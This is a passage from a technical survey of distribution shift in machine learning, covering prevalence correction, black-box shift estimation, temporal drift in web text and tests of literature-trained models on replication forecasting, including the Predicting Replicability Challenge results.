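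Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a grid of four squares. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, while the new cases come from all four. Weighting worked in one version of the problem and failed completely in another, because it had no labelled points on the right and so depended on whether the boundary learned on the left also suited the right. Their method adds labelled cases from outside the area covered by the original data directly to the training data. It did well in both versions with one labelled case per square, but it depends on having those labels.

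Covariate shift cannot be distinguished from concept shift at inputs outside the support of the old distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that p(y|x) is arbitrary wherever p(x) = 0, so nobody can say whether the relation has changed there. They propose pairing each old input with nearby new ones and comparing their outcomes. The resulting quantity is well defined, but estimating it requires labelled cases from both the old and the new data.

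### Correcting for a new prevalence

After label shift, it is enough to adjust the model's output. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a positive outcome given input x are

P(1|x)/P(0|x) = [P(x|1)/P(x|0)] · [P(1)/P(0)]

The first factor on the right stays the same under label shift. The second is the prior odds, which for a prevalence of 20% are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Dividing the equation for the new distribution by that for the old one gives

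new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose prevalence falls from 20% to 10%. The prior odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9, so the predicted odds are multiplied by 4/9 to correct for the change. A predicted probability of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1, which become 4/9, and the corrected probability is 4/13, or about 0.31.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose 20% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones have a certain test result. Among 1,000 earlier patients, 200 are ill, so 40 ill and 40 healthy patients have the result, and the risk of illness for a patient with that result is 50%. Among 1,000 new patients, 100 are ill, so 20 ill and 45 healthy patients have the result, and the risk is 20/65, or about 31%.

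Decision thresholds also have to change. A clinic that treats patients whose true risk is above 50% should now treat those whose uncorrected prediction is above about 0.69. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found, in 24 yes-or-no tasks in medical image analysis, that decision rules tuned on development data did not generalize to data with a different prevalence. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that makes predictions either all more extreme or all less extreme, was not enough, but recalibration that accounted for the new prevalence worked consistently.

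The correction needs both the old prevalence and the new one. A general language model may have had no training data for the task, and therefore no old prevalence. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead uses an implicit prior, roughly the model's average prediction on a set of development examples.

Correcting for prevalence can make predictions worse when the shift is not a label shift. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *Escherichia coli* bacteria susceptible to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between hospital units. Under pure label shift, correcting a model moved from the lowest unit to the highest would raise a predicted probability of susceptibility from 0.50 to 0.91. But the units may differ because their patients have taken different amounts of antibiotics. If the model already uses each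 patient's antibiotic history, its predictions reflect that difference, and the correction would count it twice.

The correction can also be too weak. Sometimes the prevalence changes for a reason unrelated to the recorded inputs, so P(x) stays the same and every patient's odds change by the same factor. This is concept shift. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) shows that a factor calculated from average risks is then too close to 1. In the paper's example, half the patients have a true risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, while a model predicts 14% and 60%. Multiplying the predicted odds by 2/3 corrects both groups, but the average risks give a factor of 0.725. In a real model of flare-ups in chronic lung disease, the right factor was 0.358 and the simple calculation gave 0.403. Developers can estimate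 the right factor directly if they have labelled new cases.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

Often nobody knows the new prevalence. Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, estimates it from the model's predictions on unlabelled new cases and its confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for each true outcome.

For a yes-or-no outcome, let t be the share of positive cases that the model flags, f the share of negative cases that it flags, and π the new prevalence. Predictions depend only on the inputs, so t and f stay the same under label shift. The share of new cases that the model flags is

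m = t·π + f·(1 − π), and therefore π = (m − f)/(t − f)

At the old prevalence of 20%, the test with a true-positive rate of t = 80% and a false-positive rate of f = 10% flags 24% of patients. If it now flags 17%, the new prevalence is (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 10%, lower than the flagged share. This 10% is the prevalence needed to correct the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.31.

With k possible outcomes, the same argument gives k equations, one for each predicted class, with coefficients taken from the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues require three conditions: label shift must hold, every outcome in the new population must occur in the training data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible so that the equations have one solution. With two outcomes, the matrix is invertible exactly when t and f differ. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, so the method can treat it as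 a black box. Lipton and colleagues later learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966.

A poor model does make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 new cases and known values of t and f, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 1.7 percentage points for the test above. For a test with t = 40% and f = 30%, it would be nearly 15 points, because the formula divides by t − f, which is only 0.1.

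The formula can sometimes show that label shift does not hold. If the test flagged only 5% of a large sample, the estimated prevalence would be −7%, which is impossible. A plausible result, however, does not confirm the assumption. Suppose covariate shift holds instead, with the test result as the only input. The risk is then still 67% for flagged patients and 5.3% for the others, so the new prevalence is 0.17 × 67% + 0.83 × 5.3%, or about 15.7%. The same unlabelled data thus imply a prevalence of 10% under label shift and 15.7% under covariate shift. Checking the outcomes of a few hundred randomly chosen patients, including unflagged ones, would usually be enough to decide between the two assumptions.

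Tasche (2023) states in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that if the old support covers the new one, label shift and covariate shift cannot be told apart without new labels. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a broader assumption that covers both, in which the ratio q(x,y)/p(x,y) is the product of a function of x and a function of y. Under this assumption, as the 2023 paper explains, unlabelled data no longer determine the new prevalence without further constraints. González and colleagues tested methods for estimating prevalence in simulations of several kinds of shift. Many methods that worked under label shift failed under other kinds, and none worked under all of them.

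### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

In two probability models of the same clinic, half the patients carry a certain marker. In the first model, a complication occurs in 30% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. In the second, it occurs in 10% of carriers and 30% of non-carriers. The overall complication rate is 20% in both.

Suppose the clinic changes from the first model to the second, but its predictions stay at 30% for carriers and 10% for everyone else. The AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.34, so the ranking is worse than chance. The Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.19, which is worse than the 0.16 from predicting 20% for everyone.

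No test on the inputs can detect this change, because any statistic calculated from unlabelled patients has the same distribution under both models. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time before the change still raises an alarm 5% of the time afterwards. A larger sample does not help, and neither does monitoring the predictions, which are functions of the inputs. In this example, even the overall complication rate does not reveal the change. To detect it, operators have to compare each patient's outcome with that patient's inputs.

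Many real changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes also alter the inputs, as when a new treatment appears in the medication records, and a test on the inputs can detect these. It cannot detect changes that leave the inputs unaltered, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the relation still holds.

### Cases that are hard to classify

The kind of shift can depend on which variables the model receives. Suppose a complication occurs in 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, regardless of age, and that one hospital has 20% smokers at every age while another has 60%. If the records include smoking, this is covariate shift, and weighting can correct for it. If they include only age, it is concept shift, because the risk at each age is 14% at the first hospital and 22% at the second. Weighting by age does not help, since the two hospitals have the same age distribution. Tasche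 (2023) shows that covariate shift in the full inputs guarantees covariate shift in a reduced set, for every new mix of inputs, if and only if the reduced set is as informative about the outcome as the full one. An apparent change in a disease may therefore be a change in an unrecorded variable, and recording that variable may be a better remedy than retraining the model.

By the definitions above, a change in the measuring instrument often causes concept shift in the recorded input, although González and colleagues class a damaged sensor as covariate shift because the readings change while the prevalence stays the same. If a new instrument reads 10 units too high, a reading of 100 now corresponds to an old reading of 90. The probability of disease given a reading of 100 has therefore changed, even though the relation between the true quantity and the disease has not. Unlike a reversal of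 risks, this shift is visible in the inputs, because the average reading rises by 10 units. A laboratory can correct it without outcome data by measuring the same samples on both instruments and subtracting the difference.

Zou and colleagues describe a related case in particle physics, where extra collisions add background tracks to an event. They trained models on simulated events at a background level of 10 and tested them at levels of 50 and 90. The tracks from the decay and the share of events that contained it did not change. They call this conditional shift, a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. The added noise cannot simply be subtracted, as a constant instrument offset can, and it may hide information that the model needs.

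When a guideline redefines a disease, the patients and their measurements stay the same and only the labels change. This is concept shift, although it may look like label shift because the number of diagnoses can change. If the diagnostic threshold for a blood test falls from 140 to 130, for example, diagnoses rise, but the prior correction used for label shift would be wrong. It would multiply every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, when only patients between 130 and 140 have a new diagnosis. This kind of concept shift is unusually easy to repair because the new rule is known. If the hospital kept the original measurements, its staff can relabel the old records and retrain the model immediately. Whether they should depends on the model's purpose. A model that predicts later strokes does not need to change unless the new diagnosis also changes who receives treatment.

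### Timing, and single unusual cases

Whatever its kind, drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Sudden drift happens in one step. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied hospital records from 2008 to 2019, during which the hospital switched from ICD-9, an international system of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. The number of codes grew from about 13,000 to 68,000, and the records fell into two clusters, one from before the change and one from after. Gradual drift accumulates in small steps, as when a population ages. Recurring drift returns to earlier conditions, as with winter infections. Fernández-Narro and colleagues plotted each period's data as a point, with similar periods close together. Sudden changes appeared as gaps, trends as continuous paths and seasons as loops.

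Imprecise dates can make a sudden change look gradual. In these records the year of admission is uncertain by up to a year in either direction, so even a change that took one day would look spread out.

The timing of drift affects which old data are useful for comparison. If prevalence rises by half a percentage point a month, comparing each month with the previous one may never reveal the change, even though it adds up to six points in a year. For a seasonal disease, comparing January with July produces an alarm every year, so the previous January is a better reference. Old data also remain useful when drift recurs, because last winter's cases may be a better guide to next winter than last summer's.

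A population shift also differs from a single outlier. Guan and colleagues distinguish the gradual loss of performance that typically follows a shift from the sudden failure that one anomalous input can cause, such as an extreme laboratory value or an unreadable image. A single rare case is weak evidence of a shift. A hospital with 1,000 patients a day should expect a one-in-10,000 case about every ten days, even if nothing has changed. A population can also shift without containing any unusual individual. In the worked example, every type A or type B case in the 50/50 mix could also have appeared in the 90/10 mix, and only the proportions changed.

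Operators need a sample of cases to recognise that a population has shifted, but to judge a single case they have to check whether the training data contain anything like it. Someone who asks a literature-trained model one new question has no sample of similar questions from which to estimate importance weights or a new prevalence.

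## Why the past literature may not prepare a model for a new question

Somebody with a single new question has to judge a model by how well it answered earlier ones. For a literature-trained model, there is a general argument that this can mislead:

1. The literature is a selected record. Researchers chose which questions to study, and authors and journals chose which results to publish.
2. A model trained on that record learns its regularities, and some of these reflect how people produced the record rather than how the world works.
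3. Researchers often ask a new question because the record does not settle it, so new questions tend to differ from old ones.
4. The error that a model makes on held-out parts of the record therefore need not estimate its error on new questions.

The argument removes a guarantee. It does not show that the model will do worse on new questions, which only tests can establish.

### How selection distorts the record

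The selection is well documented in psychology. In *Are most published research findings false?*, Schneck (2023) analysed 487,996 test values from 35,515 papers published between 1975 and 2017. He found substantial publication bias (a preference for publishing statistically significant results) and substantial p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result becomes significant). *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* describes a project that repeated 100 published studies. Significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies, compared with 36% of the replications. *From metric to model* reports that the average effect in the replications was about half the original size, and concludes that a measure shown to be predictive in one small study is a weak basis for an AI model.

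How much harm selection does depends on what drives it. By Bayes' theorem, the relation between question x and outcome y in the published record is

P(y | x, published) = P(y | x) · P(published | x, y) / P(published | x)

If publication depends only on the question, the two publication probabilities are equal, the record shows the true relation, and the shift is a covariate shift. This is the best objection to worrying about selection, because a record full of fashionable topics can still be accurate about each of them.

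If publication depends only on the outcome, the result is label shift. Suppose that 40% of experiments succeed and that journals publish 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Successes then make up 0.36/0.54, or 67%, of the published results. A model calibrated on these results would be too optimistic, but anyone who knew the two publication rates could correct it by dividing its predicted odds of success by three, the ratio of the rates.

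Simple reweighting can't correct the published record if laboratories hide failures more often on some topics than on others. The relation between topic and outcome in the record then differs from the real one, which is concept shift. If nobody publishes failures, the record contains none to reweight.

### Objections to the argument

Much of the literature describes causal laws, and these carry over to new cases. Ohm's law holds for resistors made after the training cutoff, so a model that has learned the law can answer questions about them as long as the law's conditions still apply. But it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the law or a shortcut, such as the bibliographic clues in *Clever Materials*, because both do well on held-out data from the same record. A model may even reproduce text left over from how people made the record. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and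 colleagues, 2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

A question may also be new in its wording but not in its mechanism. Perhaps nobody has ever written down the current through a 137-ohm resistor at 12 volts, but the answer, 0.088 amperes, follows from a relation found in many textbooks. The exact question lies outside the support of the training distribution, but the relation is familiar. Many research questions are partly like this, such as whether a known reaction also works with a slightly different catalyst. New questions therefore often differ from old ones, but not always. The questions that are new in mechanism cannot be identified from their wording, since the catalyst question, for example, is routine unless the small difference blocks the reaction.

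Retrieval makes the training cutoff matter less, because the system searches current documents when a user asks a question and gives the model what it finds. If somebody has published the answer since the cutoff, the system may find it. If nobody has, retrieval can supply relevant facts, but the model still has to apply some learned relation to them. The retrieved documents have also passed through the same selection as the training data.

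### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A model's failure on a new question does not prove that the question was unlike the training data. If a model forecasts that a trial of a new drug will succeed and the trial fails, the trial may still have been similar to those in the training data.

The model may have lacked a fact, such as a safety warning that appeared after its training cutoff. Users can check this by adding the warning to the prompt and seeing whether the forecast changes. A model can also lack a fact without any distribution shift, for example when few papers mention an old drug.

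Alternatively, a relation the model learned may not hold for the new case. For example, trials of this design may usually have succeeded when regulators accepted lower blood pressure as a success, but regulators now require fewer strokes. More facts about the drug would not help the model much, but retraining it on trials judged under the new rule would. A learned relation can fail even if the true relation has not changed, because the model may have learned an approximation that works only on the old cases, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. In the strict sense, distribution shift causes an error only when a learned relation fails.

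The result may also have been unpredictable. Suppose half of all treatments work, trials of effective treatments reach significance 80% of the time, and trials of useless ones do so 5% of the time. Someone who knew exactly which treatments work would still predict only 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 95% = 87.5% of the results correctly. If trials of effective treatments reached significance only half the time, that figure would fall to 72.5%. Schneck found that psychology studies generally fall short of the recommended 80% unless the true effects are large. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* argues that some uncertainty in the field's findings may be impossible to resolve. This claim is hard to prove, since better measurements might resolve the uncertainty.

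Excess loss measures how much larger a model's error is on new cases than that of a model trained on similar cases. It excludes error due to chance, which affects both models alike. But it combines error from missing facts with error from relations that no longer hold, because the comparison model has learned both the later facts and the later relations.

### The dispute over predicting replication from text

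A study replicates if other researchers repeat it and find the same effect. Repeating studies is slow, and when the University of Notre Dame announced a model that forecasts replication from a paper's text, it suggested that such forecasts could help researchers decide which studies to repeat first. The approach goes back to *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (Yang, Youyou and Uzzi, 2020). In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), the same three researchers trained a model on 388 psychology papers with known replication outcomes. They then applied it to more than 14,100 papers published since 2000 in six leading journals (Medical Xpress, 2023).

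The model used the words of each paper, without the p-values and sample sizes. On papers with known outcomes it was right 68% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.74. Wu and colleagues concluded from its predictions that, across the whole discipline, experiments replicate less often than other studies, papers with more media attention are more likely to fail to replicate, and the prestige of an author's university makes no difference.

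These conclusions depend on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose that 40% of studies replicate in each of two subfields. In the first, the model predicts success for 70% of the studies that replicate and 34% of those that do not, so it is 68% accurate and predicts success for 48% of all studies. If a more confident writing style in the second subfield raises those two rates to 80% and 50%, the model predicts success for 62% of its studies. The second subfield would seem 14 percentage points more replicable, entirely because of its writing style.

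Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and her co-authors objected in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), a letter to the same journal. Some of them elaborated in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They considered 388 papers an extremely small sample and argued that the 14,000 others came from drastically different journals and subfields. Wu and colleagues had also suggested using the model for studies that are especially hard to repeat, such as those that take years or need rare participants. The critics replied that such studies are even more likely to differ from the training papers.

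The researchers partly addressed this problem by training the model on one subfield and testing it on another, which is a much better test than a random split. But both sides of that test consisted of papers that somebody had chosen to replicate. According to AI Snake Oil, such papers came mostly from prestigious journals, and researchers had considered them important enough to repeat. Some regions of the world may also have been over-represented. The researchers therefore cannot learn from any split of the 388 papers how well the model does on papers that nobody selected for replication.

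A direct test would be to draw papers at random from the 14,000, repeat the studies and compare the results with the predictions. With 200 replications, the standard error of an accuracy near 68% would be about 3.3 percentage points. Some studies would be too expensive to repeat, so even this sample would be incomplete.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates among the 388 training entries, as well as three papers with contradictory outcomes. The duplicates seem to have done little harm, although duplicates can inflate a test score. After they removed these entries and tuned the model, it was right 70% of the time on the remaining 348 papers, compared with 63% for their attempt to reproduce the original model with the duplicates included.

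Mottelson and Kontogiorgos were more concerned about what the model had learned. Its predictions correlated with p-values and sample sizes that it had never been given, and Wu and colleagues had taken this as a sign that it was picking up real evidence. But the predictions also correlated with the number of nouns (r = 0.29) and, negatively, with the number of named entities, such as people and places (r = −0.45). Of 220 linguistic features, 75 correlated significantly with the predictions, and about 11 would be expected to by chance. Only five remained significant after a correction for testing so many features. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos suggest that the model learns from language style, which may vary systematically between subfields.

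A paper's writing style can be a real signal of whether its findings will replicate. In *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues examined 299 studies that had undergone replication attempts, controlling for facts such as topic, sample size, p-value and discipline. Adding the text raised the average AUROC for predicting replication from 0.696 to 0.725. Studies that replicated tended to have detailed and confident descriptions, whereas the others were vaguer and more positive in tone. This difference might reflect how much the researchers trusted their own results.

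They also trained on papers published before 2012 and tested on later ones. The AUROC was 0.820 with the text and 0.673 without it. The later group contained only about 60 studies, so the standard error of the higher figure is roughly 0.06. Even so, this is evidence against the idea that textual signals soon stop working. One limitation, shared with the cross-subfield check, is that all 299 papers had been chosen for replication.

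The critics' final objection is that if funders or journals relied on such a model, authors could imitate the style it associates with replicable work without improving their studies. Style would then stop predicting replication, and the use of the model would itself have caused the concept shift. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, which presents an earlier predictor, acknowledges a similar point. Its correlations do not identify causes, so changes in research practice may have unknown consequences.

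Wu and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). The writers at AI Snake Oil, who were a party to the dispute, complain that the reply did not engage with the substance of the criticism. The critics showed that the model's error on the 14,000 papers is unknown, which is enough to make the conclusions about the whole discipline doubtful, though they did not show that the predictions are wrong. More recent forecasts of replication, on results published after the models' training, allow a stronger test.

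### How quickly text goes out of date

A few hundred replications are too few to show how error grows as new material moves away from the training data. Thomas and colleagues studied three much larger collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022). They found that vocabulary, grammar and subject matter changed steadily, and that documents became longer and easier to compress. They also tracked the yearly average of the documents' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's meaning. Within a single collection, this average moved about as far as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013.

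Some of this change came from how the collections were compiled. The mix of websites and topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Signs of AI-written text rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the longer trends had begun well before then.

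Changes in text over time do not necessarily harm a model. To test whether they do, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Thomas and colleagues then tested each model on text from every year in its collection and calculated the excess loss.

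The excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when a model predicted text from after its training year than from before it, probably because text can discuss past events but cannot mention ones that have not happened yet. People who use a model after its training cutoff are always working in the direction with the larger loss.

This is strong evidence that the passage of time alone creates a mismatch, because the design holds the model's size, the amount of data and the difficulty of the test year constant. It is weaker evidence about scientific questions. The models were small by current standards, the loss measures how well they predict the next token of general web text, and part of the excess loss must come from new names and facts, which retrieval could supply.

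In a second set of experiments, Thomas and colleagues ran 19 openly available models on 12 collections of dated tasks, including biomedical questions, patent classification and the identification of legal precedents. They tried to predict each model's score on one year's material from its score on an earlier year's. The most recent year's score was the best single predictor, and the errors grew steadily as the gap increased from one year to eight. Using only the latest score reduced the average error compared with averaging all the earlier scores, by about a third with yearly scores and about a fifth with monthly ones. Averaging all the earlier scores is close to what a benchmark does when it reports one overall score.

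With yearly data, methods that took time into account also helped in choosing between models, roughly halving the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. With monthly data, using only the latest score predicted the scores better but did not improve the choice. Much of the improvement in prediction came from changes that affected all the models alike and so did not change their ranking.

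Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to identify the paper behind each hidden citation in a scientific text. Both scored lower as the citing papers became more recent, from 2012 to 2025. But on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both scored higher on the more recent articles.

Neither trend measures distribution shift on its own. The news articles all appeared years before these models, so the rise cannot mean that the models did well on events after their cutoff. The web may contain more text about 2020 than about 2007. In the citation task, the model chooses from all the papers in the citing paper's reference list, so if these lists have grown, the task has become harder for any model. Thomas and colleagues did not train comparison models for these tasks, so their results cannot separate changes in difficulty from changes in familiarity. Their advice to rely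 on recent scores holds either way, since a recent score reflects both.

The value of recent training data also varied by field. Some models were trained on all web text up to a given year, and others on only the last five years of it. The second group usually did better on the next year's web text and biomedical papers, but had no clear advantage on preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. Old text can evidently remain useful for a long time where a field's language and concerns change slowly.

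### Models trained only on old text

Testers can also create new questions by training a model on text from before a certain date and asking it about what came later. With an ordinary modern model, a successful "forecast" of a past event may only be recall from its training data, a problem known as lookahead bias. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. To keep modern language out of a later stage of training, they required the example answers to use almost only words from the historical source passages.

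They then gave TypewriterLM and other historical models short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to the text. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs than to those of earlier events, while a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no comparable change, so the cutoffs had an effect. But descriptions of later events also contain later names and vocabulary, so the lower probabilities could reflect missing facts, unfamiliar language, or both. The experiment also does not test whether the models' reasoning carries over.

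On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would give about 25%, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of questions correctly. Talkie-1930, a historical model with 13 billion parameters, scored 55.8%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with text up to 2019. Qwen3-4B, which has a 2025 cutoff, scored 77.4%. Models with very old cutoffs can evidently still answer some elementary science questions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing century of text, because the models also differ in size and in the amount and quality of their data.

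Keeping later information out of the training data is also difficult. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930 correctly names the US president of 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff. Library stamps, editors' notes and web addresses can all add modern text to a historical collection.

For modern science, Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, built models with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2025. The models turn papers and patents into embeddings, which researchers can use to classify or search for documents. Gebhart and Funk rebuilt the vocabulary for every year, because a vocabulary based on later text shows which terms became common. When they trained the models further on citations, they removed any citation made after the cutoff.

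In one study, models with early cutoffs could match or exceed existing scientific models trained without date limits. An old cutoff is therefore not always a handicap for sorting and comparing documents. But the models with early cutoffs also used a newer design than the existing models, which may have compensated for some of the missing text. Placing a paper near related papers is also a different task from predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

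### The "Novelty Horizon" claim

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a much stronger claim, that language models cannot produce valid scientific data beyond their training distribution. They define a task as beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or concerns something that first became known after the training cutoff. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between them.

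Whether a case falls outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor test of novelty. Suppose that each case has 10,000 independent numerical features and that there are 10,000 training cases. On any one feature, a new case from the same distribution has a probability of 2/10,001 of being higher or lower than every training case. The probability that this happens on at least one feature is about 86%, and one such feature is enough to put the case outside the hull. Most new cases would therefore fall outside the hull even though the distribution had not shifted. A novel case can also fall inside the hull. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, an input of 2 is inside the hull but unlike anything in the data.

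The condition about time is too broad as well. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse long before it happens, and a model can do the same for an eclipse after its cutoff if it writes a correct program for the calculation. Kimuya and colleagues recognise that past patterns are no basis for prediction when the future departs from them, but their definition covers all later events. The definition also states that a model cannot reliably perform any task beyond the horizon, which an experiment would have to establish.

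Kimuya and colleagues tested the claim on one electrical circuit, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. A language model wrote a script to generate measurements, first given only basic information about the circuit and then given the full experimental procedure. They compared both sets of data with measurements from the real circuit.

The generated data were unrealistic. In real measurements, voltage and current each have their own noise, so they never satisfy Ohm's law exactly. The typical deviation was about 0.006 ohms in the measured data but only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is within a computer's rounding error. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages were below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect, and the data contained far too many extreme values. A second experiment, in which the model wrote the numbers directly instead of writing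 a script, also failed.

These results are a good reason not to treat generated numbers as measurements, and checking data against Ohm's law is a useful way to detect such numbers. But the results do not show that distribution shift caused the failure. Any script that calculates current from voltage and resistance will satisfy Ohm's law almost exactly, whether the circuit is novel or uses an ordinary textbook resistor.

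Giving the model the full procedure was a sensible way to try to rule out missing facts as the cause of its failure, but the cause could still be the prompt, the particular model, a badly written script or a relation that does not carry over to this circuit. Kimuya and colleagues assume that the circuit lies outside the training data because standard texts rarely include such measurements, although they do commonly cover the physics of diodes. Testing their explanation would require a familiar circuit as a control, with equally detailed instructions and the same scoring. It would also require a comparable model trained on measurements from diode-limited circuits, to show how much better the data could have been.

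## Tests on results the models could not have read

Researchers need results that a literature-trained model cannot have read to test how well it answers newly asked questions. They can use results that appeared after its training cutoff, unpublished results, or the results of experiments that are still running. The last option is the safest because nobody knows the outcomes yet. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, a contest due to open in December 2026, will give entrants the analysis plans of unfinished social science trials and drop any trial that reports its results before the submission deadline.

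### What a fair test has to rule out

A model may correctly predict a result from before its training cutoff because it remembers the result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how much Llama-3.3-70B appeared to know already about the periods it was forecasting. The model's forecasts of companies' capital spending were more informative where this measure was high. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it disappeared for periods after the model's cutoff in December 2023, as expected if memory caused it.

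Numerical answers allow a more direct check for recall. If an estimate matches the recorded value by coincidence, the next digit will also match only about 10% of the time, whereas a remembered value will match in nearly every digit. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) applied this check to nine models. On antiviral measurements from 2025, after the models' cutoffs, estimates that matched the first digit also matched the second 9% of the time, and those that matched the first two also matched the third 11% of the time, so the models were almost certainly not recalling the values. Their estimates still had a correlation of 0.37 with the measurements.

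A system that can search the web may find and read a paper published after its training cutoff. To prevent this, testers have to switch off the search or use unpublished results.

Even when a model could not have read the results, a low score may only mean that the questions were hard. Measuring the excess loss would require training a comparable model on later text, which few researchers can afford for a large language model. A cheaper substitute is to ask the model similar questions from before its training cutoff and give both sets to human experts or a simple baseline. Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 60% on old questions to 45% on new ones, while the accuracy of experts who had read neither set of results falls from 50% to 42%. Harder questions then probably account for about 8 points of the model's 15-point drop.

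An average can also fail to show recall that affects only some questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, before and after the models' cutoffs. The average Brier score changed little. But the four Claude models in the test did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on obscure ones before the cutoff, and worse on the heavily traded markets after it. This suggests the models remembered how some prominent events turned out.

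### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In the dispute over Wu and colleagues' replication model, nobody knew the model's error on papers outside its training set. The *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), run by the US non-profit Center for Open Science, measured that kind of error. Teams could use any automated method, including large language models, to estimate how likely each of a set of published claims was to hold up in a new sample of data. The Center scored the forecasts against every completed replication, whether it succeeded or failed, so journals' preference for significant results did not affect which outcomes were counted. The benchmark was a Brier score of 0.25, the result of always guessing 0.5.

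| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE programme | SCORE programme | Health-behaviour project |
| Replication rate | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The Center published the results of round 1 in November 2025. The teams had received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They had hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects for training, but the outcomes of the 132 test claims were not yet public. Every team did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of one third, but none beat the constant guess. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers'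 preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUROC of 0.53. The forecasts therefore barely separated the claims that replicated from those that did not, and rescaling the probabilities would not have helped much.

For round 2, the Center released the outcomes of round 1 as additional training data. Fifteen teams submitted forecasts for 130 new claims by January 2026, and every team's best set of forecasts beat the benchmark. The median AUROC rose to 0.66, and the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Calibration also improved considerably, although the forecasts were still too low for the claims rated least likely to replicate and too high for those rated most likely.

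A mismatch between training and test data in round 1 would explain this improvement. Teams in that round had trained their methods on other replication projects, whereas in round 2 they could also use 132 outcomes from SCORE, the research programme that supplied the test claims. But seven of the fifteen teams were new, the eight returning teams had gained experience, and some may have switched to newer language models. Additional training data can also help when there is no shift. The organisers could separate these explanations by retraining the round 2 methods with the 132 SCORE outcomes replaced by the same number from other projects, then scoring them on the same 130 claims.

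Scoring below 0.25 is a modest achievement. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it regards automated forecasts as a workable answer to the shortage of people who can evaluate research. A calibrated forecaster would reach 0.20 by giving half the claims a probability of about 0.72 and the other half about 0.28.

In August 2026 the Center for Open Science reported round 3, which drew on the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Teams made forecasts for 46 claims, 41 of which had completed replications. The forecasts still separated the claims fairly well, with 61% of the top fifth replicating and 29% of the bottom fifth. The Center suggests that weaker calibration played a larger part in the decline. Replication rates fell well short of the forecasts where the teams were most confident of success.

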